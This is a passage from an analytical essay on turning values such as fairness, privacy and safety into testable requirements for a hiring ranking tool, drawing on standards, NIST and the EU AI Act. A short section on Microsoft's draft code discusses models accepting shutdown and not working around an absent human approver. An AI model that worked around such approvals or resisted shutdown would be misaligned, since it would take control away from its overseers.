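An assessor converts the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6. The assessor then averages the indicator scores to get a score for each criterion, and averages the criterion scores to get a score for the value, rounding each time. Some indicators can be "negative anchors", which means a G on one of them fails the whole criterion.

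The criteria themselves have no such anchors, so good grades on some can offset a bad grade on another. Fairness has three equally weighted criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A provider that did nothing about fairness during development would get a G, or 6, on that criterion. If it treated its data labellers well, ran its servers on renewable energy and recycled its hardware, it could get an A, or 0, on each of the other two. Its average would then be 2, which is a C for fairness. An employer looking for a ranking tool that treats women properly should therefore ask for the grade on the first criterion and ignore the overall one.

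A high grade on the metrics indicator also doesn't mean that the metrics came out well. Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that the document sets no minimum requirements, and leave companies, users and governments to set their own. VDE still offers the document as one of its sets of criteria for trustworthy AI. It works better as a list of questions than as a source of pass marks.

### IEEE 7000

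IEEE (2021) published the third method as a standard in September 2021, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) adopted it as an international one. Van de Poel's hierarchy can start from a value that somebody has already chosen, and the VDE document supplies five. IEEE 7000 starts with an idea for a product and makes finding the values part of the job. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists four main processes. Applied to the ranking tool, they would look roughly like this:

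1. **Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team describes how the tool will work, who will use it and whom it will affect. The output is a description that recruiters and applicants can react to.
2. **Value elicitation and prioritisation.** The team asks those people what they stand to gain or lose. Applicants returning from parental leave might say that they want someone to look at the reason for a career gap. The output is a ranked list of values.
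3. **Ethical value requirements identification.** For each important value, the team states what the tool or the organisation must do. Here it might require that a career gap alone never keeps an application from a recruiter.
4. **Risk-based design.** The team works out what could prevent that and writes system requirements to deal with it. One might be that the tool flags every low-ranked application with a gap of more than a year, so that a recruiter reads it.

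A fifth process, transparency management, accompanies the other four. The organisation also keeps a value register, which links each system requirement to the value behind it. The IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) describes how an organisation can use this register to explain why it made or failed to make a decision. If a value doesn't materialise as planned, or an unexpected one appears, the organisation can record this in the register and start another round of analysis.

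This traceability is the method's best feature. If an engineer wants to delete the flag for career gaps two years after release because it slows recruiters down, they can find out who asked for it. The ranking in step 2 is more doubtful, because the organisation that wants to sell the tool also runs the process that decides whose concerns matter most. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, report that the approach has gone through various case studies. But they advocate the approach, and a case study can show that a team followed the steps without showing that applicants were better off.

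All three methods also assume that the people who use them can act on the results. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, a user experience worker at a software company, who learned that one of its clients was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to helping this client. A senior executive in effect told them to do their jobs, and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work. Wong argues that a better tool for identifying problems wouldn't have helped Francine, because she had already identified the problem and raised it.

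### What a well-formed requirement looks like

European standards writers have drafted tests for the requirements themselves. CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025) is the October 2025 draft of a standard on quality management for providers under the AI Act, and the published text may differ from it. Clause 8.3 of the draft tells the provider to translate its legal obligations into explicit features that developers can use. The resulting requirements must be:

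- complete
- unambiguous
- able to be verified or validated
- not in conflict with each other

The provider must also keep reviewing whether they are still appropriate.

"The tool shall be fair" fails the second and third tests, because two testers could disagree about what it means and neither could prove the other wrong. "The tool shall not discriminate against women" is closer to the law but hardly easier to check before release. The hierarchy above contains a better requirement, that the share of qualified applicants selected must not differ between men and women by more than five percentage points. It is unambiguous once the provider has defined "qualified" and "selected" in writing, and anyone with the test data can verify it.

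Completeness is harder because it applies to the whole set of requirements. The requirement above doesn't mention age, disability or ethnic origin, and testing against it wouldn't reveal the omission. The best protection is probably to ask more people. The draft's clause only recommends this, saying that the provider "should consider" consultation. An example in the draft goes further, saying that for a system that recruits workers, consulting workers and their representatives is "essential" to know which impacts to investigate.

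Fairness requirements fail the fourth test more often than any other test, because some that seem reasonable cannot all be met at once when groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified.

Clause 8.4 requires the provider's test plan to include numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures for accepting a result, and to set out the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce the test. The draft doesn't supply the limits, so the provider could choose two or ten percentage points instead of five, depending on how much risk it is prepared to accept.

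### Fairness in numbers

Suppose the provider tests the ranking tool on 1,000 past applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Experienced recruiters have labelled each applicant as qualified or not. The tool "selects" an applicant if it ranks them high enough for a recruiter to consider them for an interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 60 |
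| Applicants selected | 400 | 60 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 320 | 48 |
| Selection rate | 400 ÷ 800 = 50% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 320 ÷ 400 = 80% | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 320 ÷ 400 = 80% | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% |

One common test uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, it is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, so the tool fails this test.

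Another test compares how often qualified applicants are selected in each group. The tool selects 80% of them in both groups, so it passes this test and also meets the five-point requirement, with a gap of zero. A third test, predictive parity, requires selected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The tool passes this test too, because 80% of the applicants it selects from each group are qualified.

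The system therefore fails one fairness test and passes two on the same data. The results differ because the tests correspond to different norms. The impact ratio fits the view that a large gap in outcomes needs an explanation, whatever the labels are. The second test protects qualified applicants from the tool's errors, and the third mainly protects the recruiter from a misleading list. A company that publishes only the two 80% figures is reporting accurate numbers without disclosing that it has chosen a norm.

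The result depends on the choice of test. The tool selects 80 of 400 unqualified applicants in group A (20%) but only 12 of 140 in group B (about 9%), so it would fail a test that required both kinds of error to be equally common in the two groups.

The figures for group B are also less certain than they look, because they come from only 60 qualified applicants. A measured 80% in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 88%. For group A, the range is about 76% to 84%. Although the measured gap is zero, the test can't rule out a real gap of more than five points. A careful requirement would also state how many applicants from each group the test needs.

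### Privacy and safety in numbers

The best-known number for privacy is epsilon (ε), from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. The idea is to add random noise during training so that no single person's data makes much difference to the result. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular applicant. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

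Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Epsilon thus limits the factor by which including one person's application in the data can make any result more likely. That factor is at most about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, about 2.7 if ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 if ε is 8, which is a weak guarantee. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without giving epsilon has therefore said very little about how strong the protection is.

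In a membership inference test, the tester instead attacks the finished model. The tester takes some applications that were in the training data and some that weren't, and tries to tell from the model's behaviour which are which. If the attack correctly identifies 10% of the applications that were in the data while wrongly picking out 1% of the others, the model is leaking information about who was in its training data. The result can also be checked against ε. With an ε of 1, no attack that wrongly picks out 1% can correctly identify more than about 2.7%, so a result of 10% would mean that the provider had made a mistake in its privacy method. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since a better attack might succeed.

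Both numbers concern privacy as secrecy. They don't indicate whether the past applicants agreed to this use of their data, or whether the model infers from a CV that someone has had a child. That inference relies on patterns across many people, which differential privacy is designed to preserve.

For safety, the usual measure is a failure rate, and the main mistake is to report it without a margin of error. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop when a person steps in front of it. If it stops in all of 300 trials, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. For 300 trials, this bound is 1%, or one failure in every hundred encounters, which is too high for a warehouse. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without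 a failure, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a thousand.

A requirement in this form might read: "In trials under the stated conditions, the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of failing to stop shall be below 0.1%." The bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. Three thousand trials with an adult in a bright jacket would prove little about a crouching person in a dark jacket. The provider of the ranking tool could use the same arithmetic for a technical failure, such as misreading a CV and putting the applicant at the bottom of the list.

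### Does the number measure the value?

A requirement can pass every test in the draft standard and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) take their approach to this problem from the social sciences. Nobody can directly observe fairness, job quality or a criminal's risk of reoffending, so researchers infer them from what they can observe, which always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the known harms of automated systems come from a mismatch between a concept and the measure used for it.

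One example is the models that US health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and they used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients chosen for extra care were Black. Because the model predicted cost rather than need, it could be very accurate and still miss patients who needed help.

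The word "qualified" could cause the same problem for the ranking tool. Suppose the recruiters who labelled the test data underrated group B, marking 60 of its 200 members as qualified when 100 could do the job. The tool selects only 60 people from group B, so even if all of them are qualified, it has found at most 60% of the group's qualified members, while the provider's report shows 80%. The test would not reveal this, because both the tool and the test would reflect the recruiters' mistake.

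Jacobs and Wallach recommend looking for evidence of two kinds. Reliability means that the same input gives about the same result each time. They cite a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which is hard to believe of his teaching. Validity means that the measure captures the concept, and they divide it into seven aspects. For the provider's figure of 80%, these might become the following questions:

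| Aspect of validity | Question about the fairness figure |
|---|---|
| Face | Does the result look plausible to recruiters and applicants? |
| Content | Do the labels cover what the job needs, and does the figure omit part of what the provider means by fairness? |
| Convergent | Does a second panel, labelling the same applications without seeing names, produce a similar figure? |
| Discriminant | Do the labels mostly reflect something else, such as skill at writing CVs? |
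| Predictive | Do people with the label "qualified" do well when an employer hires them? |
| Hypothesis | Does the figure get worse, as it should, when the provider trains a deliberately biased version? |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the figure? Do recruiters stop reading low-ranked applications? |

Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree. This is hard to fit into a gate that a system either passes or fails. A provider can still require evidence of validity, for example by having a second panel relabel a sample before anyone calculates the metric.

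The problem is bigger for systems that write text. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements, and criticizes AI researchers for tending to go straight from the concept to the instruments. Suppose the ranking tool also wrote feedback to rejected applicants, and the provider wanted to know how often it demeaned them. Following the researchers' example, the provider might count comparisons of a social group to animals, objects or diseases. A colleague might point out that this list omits slurs, and people with disabilities might add that it omits being called "inspirational". They could raise these objections to a written definition but probably not to classifier code, so Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down separately.

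Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, lacked such a definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, they gave only a general idea of what a stereotype is, so the paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation counts. Scoring with a model instead of people doesn't avoid the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions to language models that grade other models' outputs, where random errors make the grades unreliable and systematic errors make them invalid.

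Wallach and colleagues argue that current tests aren't good enough for systems in such wide use, though they concede that changing the practice will take a lot of work. They report hearing the objection that the tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them. A provider with a release date might reasonably object in a similar way that no measure of fairness will satisfy all these questions, and that an imperfect number is better than none.

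A better reply is that people can contest a measure, even an imperfect one, only if it is stated. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) gives the example of an employer who promises to hire the "most qualified applicant", a standard that leaves wide room for interpretation. Computing requires someone to specify the inputs and the goal, which can make a policy debate clearer. Human recruiters have always had some working idea of who is qualified, but rejected applicants have rarely been able to examine it.

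This is a good argument for writing the number down, but its strength depends on who can read the number. Jacobs and Wallach warn that expressing a dispute about values in mathematics can hide the dispute from the people it affects most. An impact ratio in a confidential test report is hardly easier to contest than a recruiter's hunch. If the provider publishes the norm, the source of the labels and the table of results together, a rejected applicant from group B can ask who decided that only 60 of the 200 were qualified.

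## What frameworks do when values conflict

The ranking tool failed the four-fifths rule but passed two other fairness tests on the same 1,000 applications. An employer might reasonably ask for a version with an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and equal figures for both groups on the other two tests. Such a version is mathematically impossible as long as the labels mark 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified.

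### Why the fairness tests conflict

The problem became well known through a dispute about American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting which defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people, because its errors disadvantaged them more. The software's maker replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that several common fairness criteria can't all hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. The first version of the paper (Chouldechova, 2016) had shown that the unequal errors ProPublica found resulted directly from applying an equally predictive tool to two such groups.

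The proof needs four quantities for each group. In hiring terms, they are:

- p, the share of applicants who are qualified
- the false negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified applicants whom the tool misses
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected applicants who are qualified
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects

The first three determine the fourth:

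1. A group of N applicants contains pN qualified people, and the tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. Among the people it selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. It therefore selects pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified people.
3. Dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

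The ranking tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for group B. The rates differ only because p differs. They could match only if the tool selected no unqualified applicants or no qualified ones.

The same quantities explain why the tool fails the four-fifths rule. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) ÷ PPV, so if PPV and FNR are equal in both groups, the impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.60. Even a tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would score 0.60.

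The provider could raise group B's selections from 60 to 80, which brings the impact ratio up to 0.80. But only 60 of group B's applicants are qualified, so PPV falls to 75% or less. Even 75% would require the tool to select every qualified person in group B but only 80% of them in group A, which breaks the five-point requirement. Under that requirement, the tool can select at most 51 of the 60, and PPV falls to 64% at best. The obvious way to select more people from group B is to lower its cut-off score, which US law has prohibited for employment tests since 1991 where the groups differ by race or sex.

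Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Say the tool gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, meant as the chance that they are qualified. One might want three things from these scores:

- They are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and so on.
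- Qualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified applicants have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants in both groups, and x the average score of unqualified ones. In group A, 400y + 400x = 400, so x = 1 − y. In group B, 60y + 140x = 60, so x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

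No tool predicts perfectly, but the theorem's exception for equal shares may apply. If the recruiters underrated group B when they labelled the data, the true shares could be equal, and a tool could pass all the tests. A provider should therefore have someone check the labels before it cites the theorem to excuse a low impact ratio.

If the shares really differ, someone has to choose which test to give up, and the choice depends on who suffers from each error. In a court, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. In hiring, it gives an unqualified applicant an interview that they will probably fail. Unequal false positive rates are therefore a serious problem with the court software but a fairly minor one with the ranking tool, where the worse error is to miss a qualified applicant.

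### When fairness needs private information

Fairness also conflicts with other values, most directly with privacy. To compare selection rates by ethnic origin or disability, a tester has to know which applicants belong to which group. The GDPR treats data about both as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing rates by sex or age is legally easier.

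The AI Act originally had an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to test for bias. In July 2026 the European Union deleted it and added a wider one, Article 4a. A provider may "exceptionally" use the data, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
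- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the provider documents.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

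The new article extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the amending law's preamble, deployers and systems outside the high-risk category can also cause bias. The article permits testing by these added groups but does not require it. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text uses the words "strictly necessary" throughout.

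The provider of the ranking tool can already rely on the permission as it prepares for the duties that start in December 2027. But the conditions will make some tests awkward. If an employer asks applicants for their ethnic origin, it apparently can't pass the answers to the provider, which has the model and probably the expertise, so the employer would have to run the comparison itself. If the provider corrects a bias, deletes the data and retrains the tool a year later, it will need to collect the data again.

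Protecting the training data can create a different conflict, because it may reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. NIST warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and that this can affect fairness. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise to hide each person in a count, and the amount needed depends on the privacy parameter ε, not on the size of the group. With an ε of 0.1, a standard method typically changes a count by about 14. If the provider is estimating how many applicants are qualified, an error of 14 is less than two percentage points for group A's 800 applicants but seven points for group B's 200.

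With an ε of 1, the errors shrink to about 0.2 and 0.7 points, which hardly matter, though the privacy guarantee is weaker. Training a model is more complicated than counting, but there too the noise most easily hides patterns found in only a few people's data. More data from group B would help, but getting it would mean collecting personal information from more of its members.

### Leaving the balance to the organisation

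There are at least four ways to settle such conflicts. Applied to the question of whether the provider may collect ethnic origin to test its tool, they give different answers:

| Way of deciding | Rule | May the provider collect ethnic origin? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own balance | The company weighs the values and explains its choice | Yes, if it can justify doing so |
| Fixed priority | The higher-ranked value always wins | No if privacy ranks higher, yes if fairness does |
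| Minimum levels | Every value must reach its own minimum | Yes, if its handling of the data meets the minimum for privacy |
| Proportionality | The gain to one value must justify the loss to the other | Yes, if nothing less intrusive works and the suspected discrimination is serious enough |

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to balance conflicting values. Its framework mentions several likely conflicts, such as predictive accuracy against interpretability (how well people can understand what an output means). NIST explains that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values relevant to the context, and the organisation should be transparent about its choice and able to justify it. NIST also says that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that users may select the parts that suit their needs.

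This flexibility makes sense for a document that must cover power grids as well as hiring. But one provider could drop the four-fifths rule, another could drop predictive parity, and both could correctly claim to follow NIST. As under IEEE 7000, the company that weighs the conflicting values also wants to sell the tool.

### Fixed priorities

A fixed priority removes most of that discretion. A recent example is the draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft published for comment on 14 September 2026 and which covers the behaviour of its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described the code as a constitution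 of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

Under the draft code, if the employer's AI agent has to invite applicants to interviews by a deadline and a recruiter who must approve the list is on holiday, the agent should miss the deadline. A fixed ranking suits this kind of case because the model is acting alone in the middle of a task. If it could weigh human control against the benefits of finishing, people would have control only when the model agreed.

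Strict rankings work less well for deciding how to design a product. If human control always came before every other value, a recruiter would have to read all 1,000 applications, and the tool would serve no purpose. Someone has to decide how much human control is enough, and once that level is met, other values count again. Rankings are also hard to agree on. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) notes that attempts to rank the EU's fundamental rights in a strict order have so far failed.

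### Minimum levels

Setting a minimum level for every value prevents a good result on one from making up for a failure on another. The VDE method allows this because it averages its grades. NIST comes close to the idea of minimums when it describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it doesn't set any.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets EU law to mean that harm to the recognised core of a fundamental right always outweighs any purpose the AI system has. Outside that core, the purpose can make a difference. For example, the AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

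Minimum levels protect people whose losses an average would hide, but a system may be unable to meet every minimum. Suppose the provider requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and allows a gap of no more than five points on each of the other two tests. If group A's results stay as they are, the tool can select at most 68 people from group B, of whom 51 are qualified, so the impact ratio reaches only 0.68. The provider then has to relax a minimum or shelve the tool, and although shelving it may well be right, the minimums alone don't determine which to do.

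### Weighing by proportionality

European courts usually handle conflicts between rights by asking whether an interference with one is proportionate to the benefit for the other. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy divides this into three tests. For the provider that wants to collect ethnic origin, they would be:

1. **Suitability.** Does collecting the data help to find discrimination?
2. **Necessity.** Is there a less intrusive way that works equally well? The first condition in Article 4a covers much the same ground.
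3. **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** Is finding the discrimination important enough to justify the loss of privacy?

Alexy expressed the third test as a formula, which Novelli and colleagues simplify to

W = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy).

I is how seriously the decision interferes with one value, here privacy, and C is how important it is in this case to satisfy the competing value, here non-discrimination. Wx and Wy, the abstract weights, are how much each value matters in general. If W is above 1, the value being interfered with should prevail, and if it is below 1, the competing value should.

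Novelli and colleagues score importance as light (1), moderate (2), severe (4) or major (16), and use the same numbers for the abstract weights. Suppose the provider also uses this scale for the loss of privacy, and rates the loss as moderate because only two employees can see the data. It rates the importance of finding discrimination as severe and gives both values a weight of 4. Then W = (2 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 0.5, and the provider may collect the data. If it planned to let all its staff see the data, it might rate the loss of privacy as major. W would then be 4, and privacy would take priority.

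Novelli and colleagues instead use the formula to judge whether one of the AI Act's risk categories suits a particular system. The interference is then the burden that the category's rules place on the system's purpose. They score this burden as 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk duties, 2 for the limited-risk duties and 1 for the minimal-risk category. They consider a category proportionate if W is between 1 and 4. A lower result suggests that the rules are too soft, and a higher one that they are too strict.

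For the ranking tool, the purpose might be the employer's freedom to run its business, and the competing value is again non-discrimination. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Judgement about the ranking tool | W with high-risk duties | W with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Both values weigh 4; preventing discrimination has severe importance (4) | 1 | 4 |
| The same, but business freedom weighs only 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
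| Both values weigh 4; preventing discrimination has moderate importance (2) | 2 | 8 |

When the weights are equal and preventing discrimination has severe importance, both the present rules and a complete ban are proportionate, so the formula doesn't favor either. Only the ban is proportionate if business freedom counts for half as much, and only the present rules are proportionate if preventing discrimination has moderate importance. Novelli and colleagues' example of software for predicting reoffending is just as sensitive to the inputs. Their result is 4, at the edge of the range, and it would be 8 if they had given the competing principle a weight of 2 instead of 4. Two of their other illustrations use the number 8, which isn't on their scale.

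### Do the numbers hide the judgement?

This sensitivity supports the main objection to weighing rights with numbers, which is that the arithmetic makes judgements look more objective than they are. A 4 for non-discrimination is someone's judgement that the right matters a great deal, not a measurement. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can assign binding numerical values to rights in advance. They use numbers for clarity and accept that people could compare the same factors without them.

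Gasiola and colleagues also worry that providers who can choose the method may pick the interpretation that gives the lowest risk, which they call "risk hacking". For example, a provider that assigns zero probability to any harm it has not observed has a good reason to collect very little data.

As with fairness metrics, the reply is that somebody has to make the judgement anyway, and others can review a stated number. If the provider discloses that it rated the importance of preventing discrimination as moderate, the applicant can argue that it is severe, and a court can see how that changes the result. Courts also put numbers on rights when they award damages. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. They argue that people can at least rank harms by how seriously they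 interfere with rights, though they don't think every right has a price.

A framework can also keep proportionality without using numbers. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), written in part by two of the researchers behind the 2024 formula, proposes settling conflicts through rules that hold until some further fact defeats them. For example, a provider may use ethnic origin to test for bias unless anonymised data would work or an outsider could see the data. Article 4a has roughly this form. Lawyers are used to arguing about exceptions, so they would probably find such rules easier to apply than a formula, though someone still has to decide which exceptions to include.

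Publishing the numbers helps less if the provider chooses them all. Novelli and colleagues suggest that the Commission could set the abstract weights and national authorities could assess individual cases, with the EU Court of Justice making the final decision. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates of probability under several interpretations. It would also make sense to require results under several sets of weights. A provider of a ranking tool would then have to publish every row of a table like the one above, including the row in which only a ban is proportionate.

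## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the provider gives up the four-fifths rule and keeps the version of the tool that selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. That version still misses 92 of the 460 qualified people in the test data. More testing could make that estimate of the miss rate more precise, but it couldn't show whether missing one qualified applicant in five is acceptable for a product on sale. Someone has to set the limit on missed applicants, and frameworks differ a lot in whom they leave that decision to.

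### From a measured risk to a release

The most detailed European procedure for drawing the line is the draft standard EN 18228, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the two European standards bodies sent out for comment in May. It is meant for providers and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It leaves out risks to the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity. Its clauses put the work in roughly this order:

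1. **Criteria.** Management sets a policy for what counts as acceptable. The provider uses it to establish criteria for residual risks and for the overall residual risk.
2. **Analysis.** The provider writes down the system's intended purpose and the misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then looks for hazards and estimates how probable and how severe the resulting harm would be.
3. **Evaluation.** It compares each estimate with the criteria.
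4. **Control.** It reduces the risks, checks that the measures work, and evaluates what remains.
5. **Overall judgement.** It evaluates all the remaining risks together and reviews the whole process.

For the ranking tool, the hazard might be a set of old hiring decisions that favoured people without career gaps. It leads to harm when the model learns this preference, a woman returning from parental leave applies, and the recruiter reads only the top of the list, so she loses an interview. Writing out these steps is useful because the provider can prevent the harm at several of them.

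The provider's criteria might fit in a small table. The columns show what share of the people exposed to a risk suffer the harm.

| Severity of the harm | Under 1% | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: an applicant gets a late reply | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Serious: a qualified applicant loses an interview | Accept | Accept | Reduce |
| Severe: a qualified applicant loses interviews at most local employers | Accept | Reduce | Reduce |

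Missing 20% of qualified applicants is a serious harm in the right-hand column, so the provider has to reduce it. Suppose the provider tells employers to have a recruiter read a random half of the 540 applications that the tool didn't select. If the recruiter recognises every qualified applicant among those 270, the number missed falls from 92 to about 46, or 10% of qualified applicants. The provider may accept that rate.

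If management had set the limit at 5% instead, recruiters would have had to read three quarters of the 540, or 405 applications. With the stricter limit, recruiters read another 135 applications for every thousand the employer receives. A provider knows this when it chooses the limit, and it knows that employers buy the tool to avoid reading applications.

The overall judgement is needed because risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the ranking still misses 10% of qualified applicants after the recruiter's check, the software loses 4% of applications because of unusual file formats, and 5% of interview invitations end up in spam folders. Each of these risks is within the 10% limit. But if they are independent, a qualified applicant's chance of getting through all three is 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 82%, so about 18% of qualified applicants miss out on an interview.

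### What the draft leaves to the provider

The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". "Objective" probably means that another person could check whether a risk meets the criterion, so a limit of 40% would be as objective as a limit of 10%.

The introduction does give the provider one outside reference point for deciding whether a system is suitable for the market. The provider must consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft explains as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. This requirement should catch a provider whose tool is much worse than its competitors', but it protects applicants less if every tool on the market misses a fifth of the people who could do the job.

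Much of this structure comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also requires manufacturers to set criteria but doesn't specify the acceptable levels. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers weigh a risk they can't reduce any further against the medical benefit, a step that has no counterpart in the draft's list of clauses. Weighing the two makes sense for medical devices because the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit too. The ranking tool mostly benefits the employer, while applicants bear most of the risk.

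In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum, Prinzie writes that engineers have many methods for setting an acceptable risk to health or safety but lack methods for fundamental rights. If a system wrongly rejects a student from an education programme, for example, its benefits to others typically can't make up for infringing that student's right to education. Prinzie asked readers to suggest methods. The one reply recommended transparency, explainability and involving the people affected, but didn't propose a way to decide how much risk is acceptable.

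Annex C of the draft EN 18228 addresses this problem in about five pages, covering how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Annex D has one page on the objective evidence for such criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which for the ranking tool could include the test results, court rulings on discrimination in hiring, or a survey of applicants. Both annexes are "informative", meaning that they give guidance and a provider can conform to the standard without following them.

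### Article 9 and NIST

The AI Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Article 9 requires that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not identify who makes that judgement. The provider must run the risk management system, so it judges first, and an authority or a court may later disagree.

But unlike a table of criteria, Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is technically feasible. If retraining could halve the number of qualified applicants the tool misses, the provider arguably has to retrain it, even if the current figure meets the provider's own criterion. The Act also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.

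NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST expects tolerance to depend on the context, the law and the organisation's priorities, and to change over time. But where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risks sufficiently.

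The word "tolerance" is awkward when an organisation is deciding how much risk other people will bear. A company can sensibly decide how much of its own money to risk, but the provider of the ranking tool is deciding how many applicants will miss out on an interview.

The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could support the AI Act's requirement for quality management. It ruled the standard unsuitable after finding "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in their overall objectives.

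### Canada's fixed scoring

Canada's federal government has gone further towards deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable. The directive on automated decisions that Irigoyen and colleagues describe requires departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. Some questions measure risk, such as who the decision affects, how long the effects last and where the data came from. Others measure mitigation, such as whether the department consulted people and tested the data for bias. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, sets the points and the thresholds.

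Suppose a federal department wants to use the ranking tool to hire clerks. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the risk questions carry 200 points and the mitigation questions 50.

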